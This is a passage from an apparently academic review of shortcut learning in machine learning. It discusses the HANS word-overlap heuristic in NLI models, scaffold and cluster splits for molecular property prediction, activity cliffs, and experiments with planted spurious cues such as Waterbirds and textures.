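HANS sentences are short and artificial, and some are very odd, such as "The senators paid in the office danced", so the models may have failed because their training data contained nothing similar. Their almost perfect results on the entailed half of HANS, which uses similar words and constructions, are some evidence against this. But a model might also answer "entailment" by default for strange sentences, or because short hypotheses are more often entailed. HANS can't rule out these explanations, since it contains no pairs with equally short hypotheses and few shared words.

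A second dataset makes length an unlikely explanation. McCoy and colleagues tested their BERT on comparisons written by other researchers, in which the hypothesis swaps the two things compared. One premise says a "famous and arrogant cat" is not more nasty than a dog with glasses in a white dress, and its hypothesis has the same seventeen or so words in a different order. BERT got every entailed pair right. On non-entailed pairs, it scored 28% when the sentences were short and 26% when they were long. These sentences are also artificial, and even stranger than those in HANS, but they use different vocabulary and grammar.

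The thousand pairs generated from each template test nearly the same thing, so HANS is closer to a test with 30 questions than one with 30,000. BERT's scores on the five non-entailed constituent templates ranged from 0% to 50%, so a different choice of templates could have changed the average considerably. It is better to treat the overall percentage as a rough summary and look at the templates separately.

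The most important limitation is that HANS doesn't measure how often the heuristic would mislead a model in ordinary text. Half of the pairs in HANS are exceptions to the heuristic, but such exceptions are very rare in MNLI. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, tested the effect of overlap on MNLI's own sentences. They hid every word that didn't occur in both the premise and the hypothesis, and trained a network to guess the label from what remained. It reached 56% accuracy. They also tested BART, another pretrained network, with all the words visible. BART scored 86.4% on the whole development set and 79.7% on the pairs that a network given only the shared words got wrong.

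A drop of seven points is far smaller than the gap between the two halves of HANS. Some of the drop may come from mislabelled pairs, as with the hard subsets of Gururangan and colleagues. The two results are compatible, though, because most pairs in MNLI share only some of their words, which leaves a model plenty of other evidence, while HANS removes almost all evidence except grammar.

Models' errors on MNLI's own sentences also show signs of the heuristic. In one premise, a man named Ca'daan leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis has him borrowing Whitebelly, and all 100 BERT runs missed the contradiction. Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 confident errors. In 51% of them the model wrongly answered "entailment", and most of those pairs (43% of all 1,000) had at least five words in common. This is weaker evidence than their result for negation,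 because they don't report how many MNLI pairs overall share that many words. Ravuru and Srivastava provide more direct evidence. When they edited MNLI pairs to reduce the overlap, BERT's probability of entailment fell by 11 to 15 percentage points.

HANS is therefore good evidence that these models rely on shared words, but it can't be used to estimate how many errors they would make on typical sentences. That depends on how often people write a false hypothesis using only the words of the premise.

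### Errors when few words are shared

A model that predicts entailment when sentences share many words may also wrongly predict non-entailment when they share few. HANS cannot detect the second error, because its hypotheses use only words from their premises. MNLI contains at least one plausible example. "Clearly, yes" entails "Obviously, the answer is yes", but the two sentences share only the word "yes", and all 100 BERT runs got the pair wrong.

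*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompted models tended to be less accurate on datasets where the paired sentences overlapped less, as measured by the number of character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. But those datasets also tended to have longer sentences, and lower accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models wrongly rejected entailments or made some other mistake. A better test would be to replace words in entailed hypotheses with synonyms and count how often the models' answers changed.

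Models can also err towards non-entailment when every word is shared. Min and colleagues gave BERT a graph of each sentence's meaning, recording who does what to whom, in the hope that it would look beyond the wording. The models with graphs labelled about 87% of HANS as non-entailment, apparently because the graphs made small differences between the sentences more prominent. When the graphs were supplied as text, the published figures imply an accuracy of roughly 84% on non-entailed pairs and 10% on entailed ones, almost the reverse of ordinary BERT. Overall accuracy changed little (47% with the graphs and 52% without), and accuracy on the non-entailed half alone would suggest a large improvement.

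## Molecules: tests on new scaffolds and on near-identical pairs

In HANS, the cue stays while the right answer changes. Activity cliffs, pairs of nearly identical compounds that differ greatly in activity, are a natural equivalent for molecules. The more common test in molecular property prediction removes the cue instead. It uses only molecules whose scaffolds don't occur in the training data, so a model can't do well just by remembering which scaffolds tend to be active.

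### How to split a dataset by scaffold

Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, describe the procedure in three steps. A program works out the Bemis–Murcko scaffold of each molecule, groups the molecules with identical scaffolds, and puts each whole group into either the training data or the test set. Six compounds are enough to show what happens:

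| Compound | Scaffold |
|---|---|
| Aspirin | Benzene |
| Paracetamol | Benzene |
| Vorinostat (a cancer drug) | Benzene |
| Niacin (vitamin B3) | Pyridine |
| Pyroxamide (a relative of vorinostat) | Pyridine |
| Naproxen | Naphthalene |

Benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms, pyridine is the same ring with a nitrogen in place of one carbon, and naphthalene is two carbon rings that share a side. If the program puts the pyridine group in the test set and the rest in the training data, it separates vorinostat from pyroxamide, which differs from it only at that one position of the ring, but keeps it with aspirin, which has little in common with it beyond the benzene ring.

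The groups in a dataset of thousands of molecules can be divided between training and test sets in many ways. Fooladi and colleagues generated up to 100 candidate splits of each dataset and kept those with about the same share of active compounds in both sets. A lower test score should then reflect the new structures and not a different share of active compounds.

### From random splits to new scaffolds

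Fooladi and colleagues trained 14 types of model on eight datasets. Three types use fingerprints, and eleven are graph neural networks, which treat atoms as nodes and bonds as links. Five of the datasets, whose names start with CYP, record whether a compound inhibits a particular liver enzyme. The other three record whether a compound is active against HIV, whether it causes mutations (AMES), and whether it blocks an ion channel that helps regulate the heartbeat (hERG). The table gives the average ROC AUC on the test set for three ways of splitting the data.

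| Dataset | Random split | New scaffolds | Heaviest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYP1A2 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| CYP2C9 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| CYP2C19 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| CYP2D6 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| CYP3A4 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| HIV | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| AMES | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| hERG | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Switching from a random split to a scaffold split lowers the score by at most 0.03. For the last column, the models trained on the lightest 80% of the molecules and were tested on the heaviest 20%. This split allows the same scaffold in both sets, yet it gave a lower score than the scaffold split on every dataset.

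Models in different columns were trained on different data, so Fooladi and colleagues also tested each model on an in-distribution set, drawn at random from the same side of the split as its training data. The average gap in score between that set and the new scaffolds was similarly small, between 0.01 and 0.04 on each dataset.

These datasets may make scaffold splits look easier than they usually are. Most of them cover proteins that bind many unrelated compounds, and Fooladi and colleagues point out that drug companies' data contain more long series of related compounds. Holding out such a series removes much more of the relevant training data than holding out a scaffold that occurs once or twice.

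### Why a new scaffold may not be new enough

The datasets of Fooladi and colleagues have only 1.93 molecules per scaffold on average. This rises to 2.75 if scaffolds that differ only in their types of atoms and bonds, such as benzene and pyridine, count as the same. If every molecule had its own scaffold, a scaffold split would be a random split.

The vorinostat example comes from Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025), *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*. They note that benzene and pyridine are the two most common scaffolds among 48,416 molecules tested on one cancer cell line, so a scaffold split could easily separate many such near-identical pairs. To show that vorinostat and pyroxamide also have similar activity, they report a correlation of 0.938 between the two drugs' potencies, but this is weak evidence because it is based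 on only three measurements. The drugs' potencies are within a factor of two of each other against the enzyme HDAC6, but vorinostat is nearly eight times as potent against HDAC1. The pair is therefore a better example of similar structures on opposite sides of a split than of similar activity.

*Lo-Hi* found that, even with a scaffold split, 56% of HIV test molecules have a training molecule with similarity above 0.4. For CYP2D6 the figure is 78%, which may help explain why new scaffolds made no difference to the CYP2D6 scores above.

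The threshold of 0.4 comes from a study in which 143 experts from drug regulators judged 100 pairs of molecules. At a similarity of about 0.4, half of the experts considered a pair dissimilar. The threshold therefore reflects what people regard as a new molecule, which matters for patents and drug approval. It doesn't guarantee that molecules above it have similar activity or that molecules below it have different activity.

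*Lo-Hi* also provides a splitting program that enforces the threshold. It links every pair of molecules with a similarity above 0.4. Typically about 95% of a dataset then forms a single connected network, which can't be divided without separating some linked pairs. The program therefore searches for a small set of molecules whose removal breaks the network into pieces, and distributes the pieces between training and test data. For the HIV dataset, it discarded 1,598 molecules (3.8%). Making an ordinary scaffold split and then deleting every test molecule too similar to the training data would have removed 5,851 molecules.

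### Splitting by clusters of similar molecules

Another way to keep similar molecules together is to cluster them by fingerprint and hold out whole clusters. Butina clustering starts with the molecule that has the most close neighbours, groups it with those neighbours, and repeats this with the remaining molecules. It often leaves many molecules alone in their clusters. Another method first uses UMAP to compress each fingerprint to a few numbers, which is designed to keep similar molecules near each other, and then groups the molecules by those numbers with a standard clustering program.

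Guo and colleagues compared these methods on data from the US National Cancer Institute, which had tested how well 33,118 compounds slowed the growth of 60 cancer cell lines. They split the compounds into seven parts in four different ways, each time training models on six parts to predict the seventh. Their main measure was the hit rate, the share of a model's 100 top-ranked compounds that were truly active. This measure reflects the usual purpose of such models, choosing a small number of compounds to test in the laboratory.

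| Split | Average similarity to the nearest training molecule | Hit rate of Transformer-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.717 | 68% |
| Scaffold | 0.625 | 65% |
| Butina | 0.417 | 44% |
| UMAP | 0.375 | 33% |

Transformer-CNN is a neural network that takes molecules as text input. Its UMAP result is an average over the three smallest clusters. Guo and colleagues chose these to rule out a shortage of training data as the explanation, since holding out a small cluster leaves more molecules for training. But a small cluster probably also contains fewer active compounds. The 100 top-ranked molecules are 2% of a test set of 4,731 but nearly 6% of the smallest cluster of 1,801, so the hit rate could be lower there even for an equally good model.

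Their main results avoid this difficulty by merging the predictions for all seven parts, so that models rank the same compounds under every splitting method. On MCF7, a breast cancer cell line, a random forest (an average over many decision trees) had a hit rate of 97% with a random split and 43% with the UMAP split. The hit rate of GEM, a graph neural network pretrained on 20 million molecules, fell from 94% to 67%.

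Their earlier paper, *Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance* (Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester, 2024), reported an even larger fall. On one cell line, linear regression and a random forest had hit rates of about 80% under a scaffold split and 0% under a UMAP split, where GEM's hit rate was 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single test set and is calculated over all the compounds that the model predicted to be above a fixed potency, which may be a handful or several hundred. The later paper's figures are a better guide because they are always based on the top 100.

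Fooladi and colleagues also found that the average ROC AUC fell under UMAP splits, to 0.60 on HIV and 0.70 on hERG. The *Lo-Hi* splitting program produced harder tests for these two datasets, with scores of 0.55 and 0.66. The top-100 hit rate fell by 18.7% on average under UMAP splits but by only 1.8% under scaffold-based ones.

Guo and colleagues call the UMAP split more realistic because chemists now search libraries of millions or billions of compounds, most of them unlike anything in the training data. That is a good argument for models used in such searches, but it doesn't apply to chemists improving a compound they already have. They make close relatives of known molecules and need to know how accurate a model is on those.

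### Where cluster splits were no harder than random ones

In August 2026, Reimer, Do and Green reported in *Chemical space separation* that scaffold and UMAP splits are often closer to random than people assume. They made five random, five scaffold and five UMAP splits of each of eight MoleculeNet datasets. The table shows the median scores of Chemprop, a widely used graph neural network. The first five rows give ROC AUC, where higher is better, and the last three give the typical error, where lower is better.

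| Dataset | Random | Scaffold | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (inhibits an enzyme) | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| BBBP (enters the brain) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| ClinTox (toxic in trials) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| SIDER (side effects) | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| ESOL (solubility) | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| FreeSolv (energy of dissolving) | 1.23 | 1.83 | 1.12 |
| Lipophilicity (oil or water) | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

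Their headline result, that the splits were not consistently harder than random in three of the eight datasets, refers to cross-split overlap rather than these scores. Cross-split overlap is the average similarity across all pairs of one training molecule and one test molecule. In BBBP, ClinTox and Lipophilicity, it did not differ significantly between the three kinds of split.

Average similarity over all pairs is a poor way to detect close counterparts. If a test molecule has a similarity of 0.9 to one of 1,000 training molecules and 0.1 to the rest, its average similarity is 0.1008. Replacing the near-copy with one as dissimilar as the rest lowers the average only to 0.1, though a model may have depended on the near-copy for its prediction. The table suggests that this matters in practice, since Chemprop did significantly worse under the UMAP split on BBBP and Lipophilicity, two of the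 three datasets where the overlap hardly changed.

Reimer and colleagues also compared the accuracy of several models, and found a significant difference from random splits in 5 of 34 combinations of model and dataset for scaffold splits, and in 5 of 34 for UMAP splits. But the test could miss large differences. When a rank test compares five scores with five others, the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, which occurs when every score in one set is lower than every score in the other. Correcting for 34 comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.0015, so a model with one score per split could not reach significance. On BACE, a random forest's score fell from 0.87 to 0.59 under the UMAP split, and the difference was not significant. All the significant results were for Chemprop, presumably because each of its runs trained five networks and so produced more scores.

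In one of those significant results, Chemprop did better on new scaffolds than on random splits of BACE. The other four models scored between 0.86 and 0.88 on the same random splits, so Chemprop's training on them probably went wrong.

Still, part of their conclusion holds up without the significance tests. Compared with a random split, a UMAP split made little or no difference to Chemprop's performance on ClinTox and SIDER and slightly lowered its error on FreeSolv, whereas a scaffold split raised the FreeSolv error by half. FreeSolv has only 642 molecules, and the result depends on which cluster is closest in size to a fifth of the dataset. Using a particular splitting method therefore doesn't guarantee a hard test, and it makes sense to report how similar the test molecules are to the training data. Similarity to the nearest training molecules seems a better measure than the average over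 all pairs.

Reimer and colleagues also found that scaffold splits reduce the overlap more in datasets where more molecules share each scaffold (rank correlation of −0.88 across the eight datasets). This fits the explanation that scaffold splits are easy where most scaffolds are rare.

### What the scores mean for choosing a model

People often use test scores to choose a model. If models ranked in the same order on familiar and unfamiliar molecules, an in-distribution test would be enough for that choice, even if it overestimated every model's performance.

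Fooladi and colleagues plotted each trained model's ROC AUC on the OOD test set against its ROC AUC on the ID test set. Under scaffold splits, the correlation was 0.93 or 0.94, depending on the type of model. They summarise the correlation for cluster-based splits as about 0.4, but it ranged from 0.40 to 0.60 with K-means clustering and from 0.16 to 0.26 with the *Lo-Hi* program. They conclude that choosing a model by its ID score works well when the new molecules are close to the training data, but may not when they are far from it.

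The high correlation is weaker support for the first half of that conclusion than it appears, because each plot combines all eight datasets. Average ID scores range from 0.67 on AMES to about 0.88 on hERG, while the fingerprint models' scores within a dataset span only 0.056 on average. A correlation of 0.94 could arise largely because hERG is easier than AMES on both test sets, even if the ID test could not identify the best model for either. Within single datasets, under one cluster-based split, the correlation was positive for AMES, negligible for CYP2C19 and negative for CYP3A4.

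Reversals in the ranking of models are more direct evidence. Guo and colleagues found that the random forest had a higher median hit rate than GEM across the 60 cell lines with random and Butina splits, but that GEM was clearly better with UMAP splits. The earlier paper by Guo and colleagues reported the same reversal between scaffold and UMAP splits. If the UMAP split is closer to the task of searching a large library for new kinds of compound, someone who used a scaffold split to choose a model for that task would have chosen the wrong one.

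*Lo-Hi* compares two tasks. In the "Hi" task (hit identification), the model has to pick out the active molecules from a test set in which no molecule has a similarity above 0.4 to any training molecule. In the "Lo" task (lead optimisation), the model has to rank molecules by activity within clusters of at least five similar molecules. The test set consists of these clusters, and the training data contain one close relative of each. The table shows precision–recall scores for the Hi task and rank correlations for the Lo task, and higher is better for both.

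| | Hi: dopamine receptor | Hi: HIV | Lo: dopamine receptor | Lo: heart ion channel | Lo: growth factor receptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.677 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.677 | 0.040 | 0.311 | 0.472 | 0.158 |
| Chemprop | 0.782 | 0.148 | 0.298 | 0.375 | 0.161 |

The support vector machine, which here predicts from a molecule's fingerprint, clearly failed on new molecules (the Hi task), where its scores matched those of a model with no information. But it was the best or nearly the best at ranking similar molecules. Some of the differences between models are small compared with the variation between splits, and Chemprop's score on HIV varied especially widely (a standard deviation of 0.114). Most scaffold splits mix familiar and unfamiliar molecules, so they would conceal both the support vector machine's failure on new molecules and its success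 at ranking similar ones.

### Activity cliffs

Researchers disagree about how similar two molecules must be, and how different in potency, to form an activity cliff. *Large-scale prediction of activity cliffs using machine and deep learning methods* recommends thinking of the two molecules as members of the same analogue series. *Interpretation of Ligand-Based Activity Cliff Prediction Models* gives a common strict definition, in which the molecules share a core, differ at a single site, and generally differ more than a hundredfold in potency.

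The best-known benchmark, MoleculeACE, uses a looser definition. Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, took data on 30 drug targets from ChEMBL and looked for pairs of molecules that differed at least tenfold in potency. The two molecules also had to be more than 90% similar by at least one of three measures, which compare their fingerprints, the fingerprints of their scaffolds, or their structures written as text.

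Two molecules with the same scaffold are 100% similar by the second measure, whatever their side chains. Aspirin and vorinostat would count as a cliff pair if both were in the dataset for a target and one were ten times as potent as the other. MoleculeACE is therefore close to a direct test of whether models use the scaffold as a cue, but many of its pairs are probably not the nearly identical molecules that chemists usually mean by activity cliffs. This may be one reason why cliff compounds, meaning those in at least one of its pairs, are so common. They make up between 9% and 54% of the molecules, depending on the target.

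That range comes from van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2023), in *Correction to "Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs"*. A software bug had mislabelled some cliff pairs, so they retrained all the models. Their conclusions stayed the same, but many of the numbers changed, so the corrected ones are used below.

They grouped each target's molecules into five clusters and put 80% of every cluster in training, keeping the share of cliff compounds the same in the training and test sets. Only 3.5% of cliff compounds had all their cliff partners in the test set, and even for those, the training data contained very similar molecules. The test is therefore the opposite of a scaffold or cluster split, because the test structures resemble the training structures and only their activity is unexpected.

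van Tilborg and colleagues trained 24 models on each target. Errors on cliff compounds ranged from 0.58 to 1.74 log units, where 1 means a tenfold error in potency. On average, the most accurate was a support vector machine with fingerprints, which outperformed the graph neural networks, much as in the Lo task. Its error was only 0.080 log units higher on cliff compounds than on the whole test set, though the gap reached 0.32 for one target. The two errors were also closely related, with an average correlation of 0.91 across models. For most targets, choosing the model with the lowest overall error would therefore give a good choice for cliffs too.

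The average gap somewhat understates how much harder the cliff compounds are to predict, because the error on the whole test set includes them. If they make up 40% of the molecules, and a model's error is 0.76 on them and 0.68 overall, its error on the remaining molecules must be about 0.62. The gap between the two groups is then 0.14 rather than 0.08.

A September 2026 retest suggests that newer training methods have not closed the gap. In *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026) trained four types of graph neural network on the same 30 targets. With an ordinary loss, the best two had overall errors of 0.674 and 0.677. The network with the 0.677 error still had an error of 0.762 on cliff compounds when trained with the most successful of several special losses.

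Those losses penalise a network for representing two molecules similarly if their activities differ. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana plotted the representations of the cliff compounds for one target and found that the losses separated molecules by activity much better. Yet the predictions hardly improved. This is some evidence against the popular explanation that graph networks fail on cliffs mainly because they represent near-identical molecules in almost the same way, though a two-dimensional plot for a single target isn't conclusive.

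### Reliance on the scaffold or lack of similar data

A model may score lower on new scaffolds because it relied on the scaffolds in its training data, or only because that data contained nothing similar. A new ring system may interact with a protein in a way that no training example shows, and even a model that gave proper weight to every part of the molecule would then lack the data to predict the effect.

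Lack of similar training data seems to explain most of the differences in performance between splits. Fooladi and colleagues measured how far the test molecules were from their five nearest neighbours in training, without using any model, and ranked the splitting methods by this distance. This ranking had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the ranking by loss of accuracy, for both fingerprint models and graph networks. Hit rates also fell as similarity fell across the four splits of Guo and colleagues. A scaffold shortcut could still contribute, since molecules far from the training data also tend to have unfamiliar scaffolds. But it is less likely to be the general explanation, because accuracy fell further in the test on the heaviest molecules than in the split designed to remove every known scaffold.

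The mechanism is fairly clear for models that use fingerprints. *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods* points out that these models can encode only the substructures present in their training data, so a new fragment gives them no useful information. *Lo-Hi*'s support vector machine is probably an extreme case, because it predicts from a new molecule's similarity to the training molecules. When none of them are similar, it has little basis for telling one new molecule from another.

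The small losses under scaffold splits are also evidence against heavy reliance on exact scaffolds, at least in the datasets of Fooladi and colleagues. A model that only looked up the scaffold would have to guess when every scaffold was new, which would give a ROC AUC of 0.5, but the actual averages were between 0.64 and 0.85. A model could still rely on something broader, such as a general type of ring that benzene and pyridine share, and a scaffold split would not detect it.

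Activity cliffs test the shortcut explanation better, because the training data contain molecules similar to the test molecules. When two molecules share a scaffold and differ tenfold in potency, a model that used only the scaffold would predict the same potency for both, and would be wrong by at least a factor of three for one of them. Van Tilborg and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of training molecules and the error on cliffs. That is weaker evidence, because it compares different targets, and some may be harder to predict for other reasons.

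But higher errors on cliff compounds don't require a scaffold shortcut either. Most models give similar predictions for molecules with similar scaffolds or side chains, and by definition this fails on cliffs. The selection of cliff compounds also contributes to the gap, because picking pairs whose measured potencies differ greatly favours compounds with extreme values or measurement errors, and any imperfect model will do worse on those. van Tilborg and colleagues say that their analysis can't identify the mechanism behind the gap.

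The Lo task roughly tests how much models use besides the core structure. A model that gave the same prediction for every member of a cluster would get a rank correlation of zero. The support vector machine and Chemprop both scored above zero on all three targets, so they distinguish between close relatives, though only barely for the growth factor receptor. The low scores may reflect too much reliance on what the molecules share. They may also arise because the training data contain only one close relative of each cluster, which gives little information about what changing a side chain does in that family.

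A better test would vary the core and the attached groups separately. The BELKA competition came close. Its molecules came from a library that chemists assemble from standard building blocks, and *Assessing the Generalizability of Machine Learning and Physics-Based Methods with DNA-Encoded Libraries* divides the test set into three groups. In 66% of the molecules, known building blocks surround the same core as in training, a triazine ring. Another 4% have new building blocks on that core, and the remaining 30% have new building blocks and no triazine core. Accuracy fell with distance from the training data, but the last group changes both the core and the building blocks, so its results can't show which change mattered. Testing molecules with known building blocks on a new core would help separate the two effects. If a model did much worse on those molecules than on equally unfamiliar ones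 with the old core, reliance on the core would be the more likely explanation.

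## Experiments with shortcuts planted on purpose

Cues such as gender, word overlap and scaffolds come with the data, and researchers have to work around them. If researchers plant a cue themselves, they can set how often it matches the label and how strong it is, and they can train a second model on the same data without it. The cue then explains any systematic difference between the two models.

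### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, the best-known dataset of this kind, for the study in which they also tested CelebA. They cut birds out of photographs that came with an exact outline of each bird, and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, so only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl) on land.

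In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough pictures of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues calculated average accuracy by weighting the four groups by their shares of the training set. A ResNet-50 with standard training scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how closely the network fits its training pictures. The network that scored 60.0% got at least 99.9% of every training group right, including the exceptions. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy was 21.3%, and after a single pass over the data it was 6.7%, although average accuracy stayed high in both cases. The network seems to learn the background first. It must also learn something about birds when it later fits the exceptions, since the test pictures are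 new.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, provide evidence that the background itself affects accuracy on waterbirds on land, beyond the effect of having so few of them to train on. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird more or less often. As the match became more reliable, accuracy rose on birds with the usual background and fell on birds with the other one, far more than it would for a classifier that weighed both cues optimally. A more reliable background also leaves fewer exceptions to learn from, so this result alone can't separate the two explanations. But when they removed patches of the background, or its colour, accuracy on the mismatched birds went up. Neither change adds any exceptions, so scarcity can't explain the improvement.

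### How often the cue agrees with the label

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied the agreement in steps. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, assigned a texture to each class, and blended a texture into every picture. They then trained simple classifiers on fixed features taken from either the raw pixels or one of six pretrained networks. The table gives averages over the seven sets of features. The first two results are for test pictures whose texture belonged to the wrong class.

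| Texture matches label in training | Answers with the right object | Answers with the texture's class | Right object, texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no information) | 57% | 5% | 66% |
| 25% | 55% | 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 51% | 18% | 66% |
| 75% | 45% | 29% | 63% |
| 100% | 11% | 86% | 36% |

Reliance on texture grows steadily up to 75% agreement. Park and colleagues estimate that accuracy on the conflicting pictures falls by 0.187 per unit of agreement. This linear estimate fits the first four rows well but predicts about 40% accuracy at perfect agreement, where the actual accuracy is 11%. They tested nothing between 75% and 100%, which is unfortunate because many cues of interest fall in that range, including the background in Waterbirds and the lexical overlap heuristic in MNLI.

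The last column shows that even the classifiers trained with a perfect texture had learned something about the objects, since they recognised 36% of them without the texture, well above the 10% expected from guessing. A conflicting texture usually overrode what they had learned. A test that only removes a cue can therefore make a model look less dependent on it than a test that makes the cue misleading.

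Park and colleagues also trained two whole networks, whose features could adapt to the texture. At 50% agreement, these networks chose the texture's class for 56% of the conflicting pictures, compared with 18% for the classifiers on fixed features. But they recognised objects poorly, getting about 30% right even when the texture carried no information, so they had little besides the texture to use. Training first with an uninformative texture gave no lasting protection. After one further pass over data with a highly predictive texture, the share of answers that followed the texture rose from 7% to 83%.

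### Actors' names in film reviews

A cue can also be reliable but rare. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews, pairing some with positive reviews and others with negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. The test compared three versions of each review: the original, one with a name that had been paired with positive reviews, and one with a name that had been paired with negative reviews.

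| Accuracy | Good actor | Original | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Negative reviews | 33% | 70% | 87% |

The versions differ only in the name, so the name must cause the difference in accuracy. When the names occurred in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Names that sometimes appeared in the wrong class during training also influenced the model.

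The model reached only 77% accuracy on the original reviews, and a more accurate one might have given the names less weight. Still, the result makes it less surprising that models learn the lexical overlap heuristic from so few MNLI pairs.

### Easy cues against reliable ones

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether a network would rely on a cue that is easy to extract over one that is more often right. Each input was 32 bits. The first 16 contained an easy cue, which a network could extract with a weighted sum. The other 16 contained a hard cue, which depended on a combination of bits. The simplest such rule is whether exactly one of two bits is 1, where neither bit is informative by itself.

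The hard cue matched the label in 90% of examples throughout. When the easy cue matched the label in only 80%, the network already relied more on the easy cue, although using the hard cue alone would have halved its errors. However, the network had only 256 training examples, and more data might have helped it learn the hard cue.

Hermann and colleagues later gave these two properties names. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input. To vary them separately, they generated inputs of 100 numbers each by the formula

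x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here z_s and z_c are the values of the shortcut cue and the core cue, w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c set the size of each cue in the input. The predictivity of a cue is the share of examples in which the sign of its value matches the label, +1 or −1. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more prominent but no more informative, since a classifier could scale it back down.

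The two cues were correlated, so even an optimal classifier would have relied partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore scored each network from −1 (its decisions follow only the core cue) to +1 (only the shortcut) and subtracted the optimal classifier's score. They call the difference the shortcut bias.

When two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. They still showed a clear shortcut bias when the core cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right 85% of the time but was 64 times as large. The bias grew as the networks got deeper. Linear networks had little of it, but one hidden layer with a nonlinear step was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also derive this difference mathematically for a simplified network.

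In images, a factor much smaller than 64 was enough. Each image showed a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues, and the sizes of the shapes varied. At a size ratio of four, ResNet-18 was biased towards the larger shape even when it was the less predictive one. This may help explain why backgrounds so often become shortcuts, since they usually cover more of a picture than the object does.

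### Several perfect cues at once

If several cues each predict the label perfectly, the training data give no reason to prefer any of them. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used such data in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* to compare cues directly. Suppose that every triangle in training is small and red, every square is medium-sized and green, and every ellipse is large and blue. The network's answer for a large green triangle then shows whether it relies on size, colour or shape.

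Three kinds of network were tested on simple figures like these, with colour, size, shape and orientation as the possible cues. Nearly 100% of answers followed colour every time. When colour was not among the cues, the networks followed size. The complexity of each cue was estimated by searching for the smallest network of a given type that could learn it. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The order of preference matches this ranking, with the simplest cue preferred most.

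Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on UTKFace, a set of about 33,000 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They planted the correlations by choosing which photographs to include. No cue dominated completely, but all three kinds of network preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these cues accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on new photographs with the same correlations, so the researchers suspect that the networks also used some unlabelled cue.

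The order for faces probably depends in part on how the researchers defined the classes. They reduced each attribute to two classes and chose the age ranges so that the classes were equally large. If the ranges meet at a single age, people just above and just below it look much alike, which makes age hard to learn. Some pairs of ethnic groups may differ more clearly. The experiment doesn't include hair colour, so it doesn't show whether gender is easier to learn than blond hair.

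Hermann and Lampinen ran a similar comparison of colour, shape and texture, but measured how well a simple classifier could read each cue from the network's internal activity. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. The order was the same in an untrained network, which suggests a way to predict which cue a network will favour without training it. This ranking is probably not general, because networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, tend to classify by texture more than by shape. The order presumably depends on how distinct the particular textures and shapes are.

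### Network type and learning rate

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared network types by adding a 4 × 4 pixel white square to every training picture. The square's position always identified the class. When they tested the networks on pictures without the square, vision transformers, which compare patches from all over the picture, lost the most accuracy, and convolutional networks lost the least.

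This is about what one would expect when the cue is a position, as in the stars and moons example. The order can reverse with a different cue, so a claim that one type of network is more prone to shortcuts should specify which shortcuts. Park and colleagues trained two small networks, one convolutional and one based on attention, the mechanism in transformers, on handwritten digits with a texture that always matched the digit. On pictures where the texture and digit conflicted, the convolutional network recognised 3% of the digits and the attention-based network recognised 48%.

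Results on the learning rate seem to contradict each other. Suhail and Sethi found that a higher rate made all their networks more dependent on the white square. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that higher rates made networks less dependent on planted cues, such as the colour of a digit or a brighter digit beside the one to be recognised. They saw the same effect in CelebA and Waterbirds.

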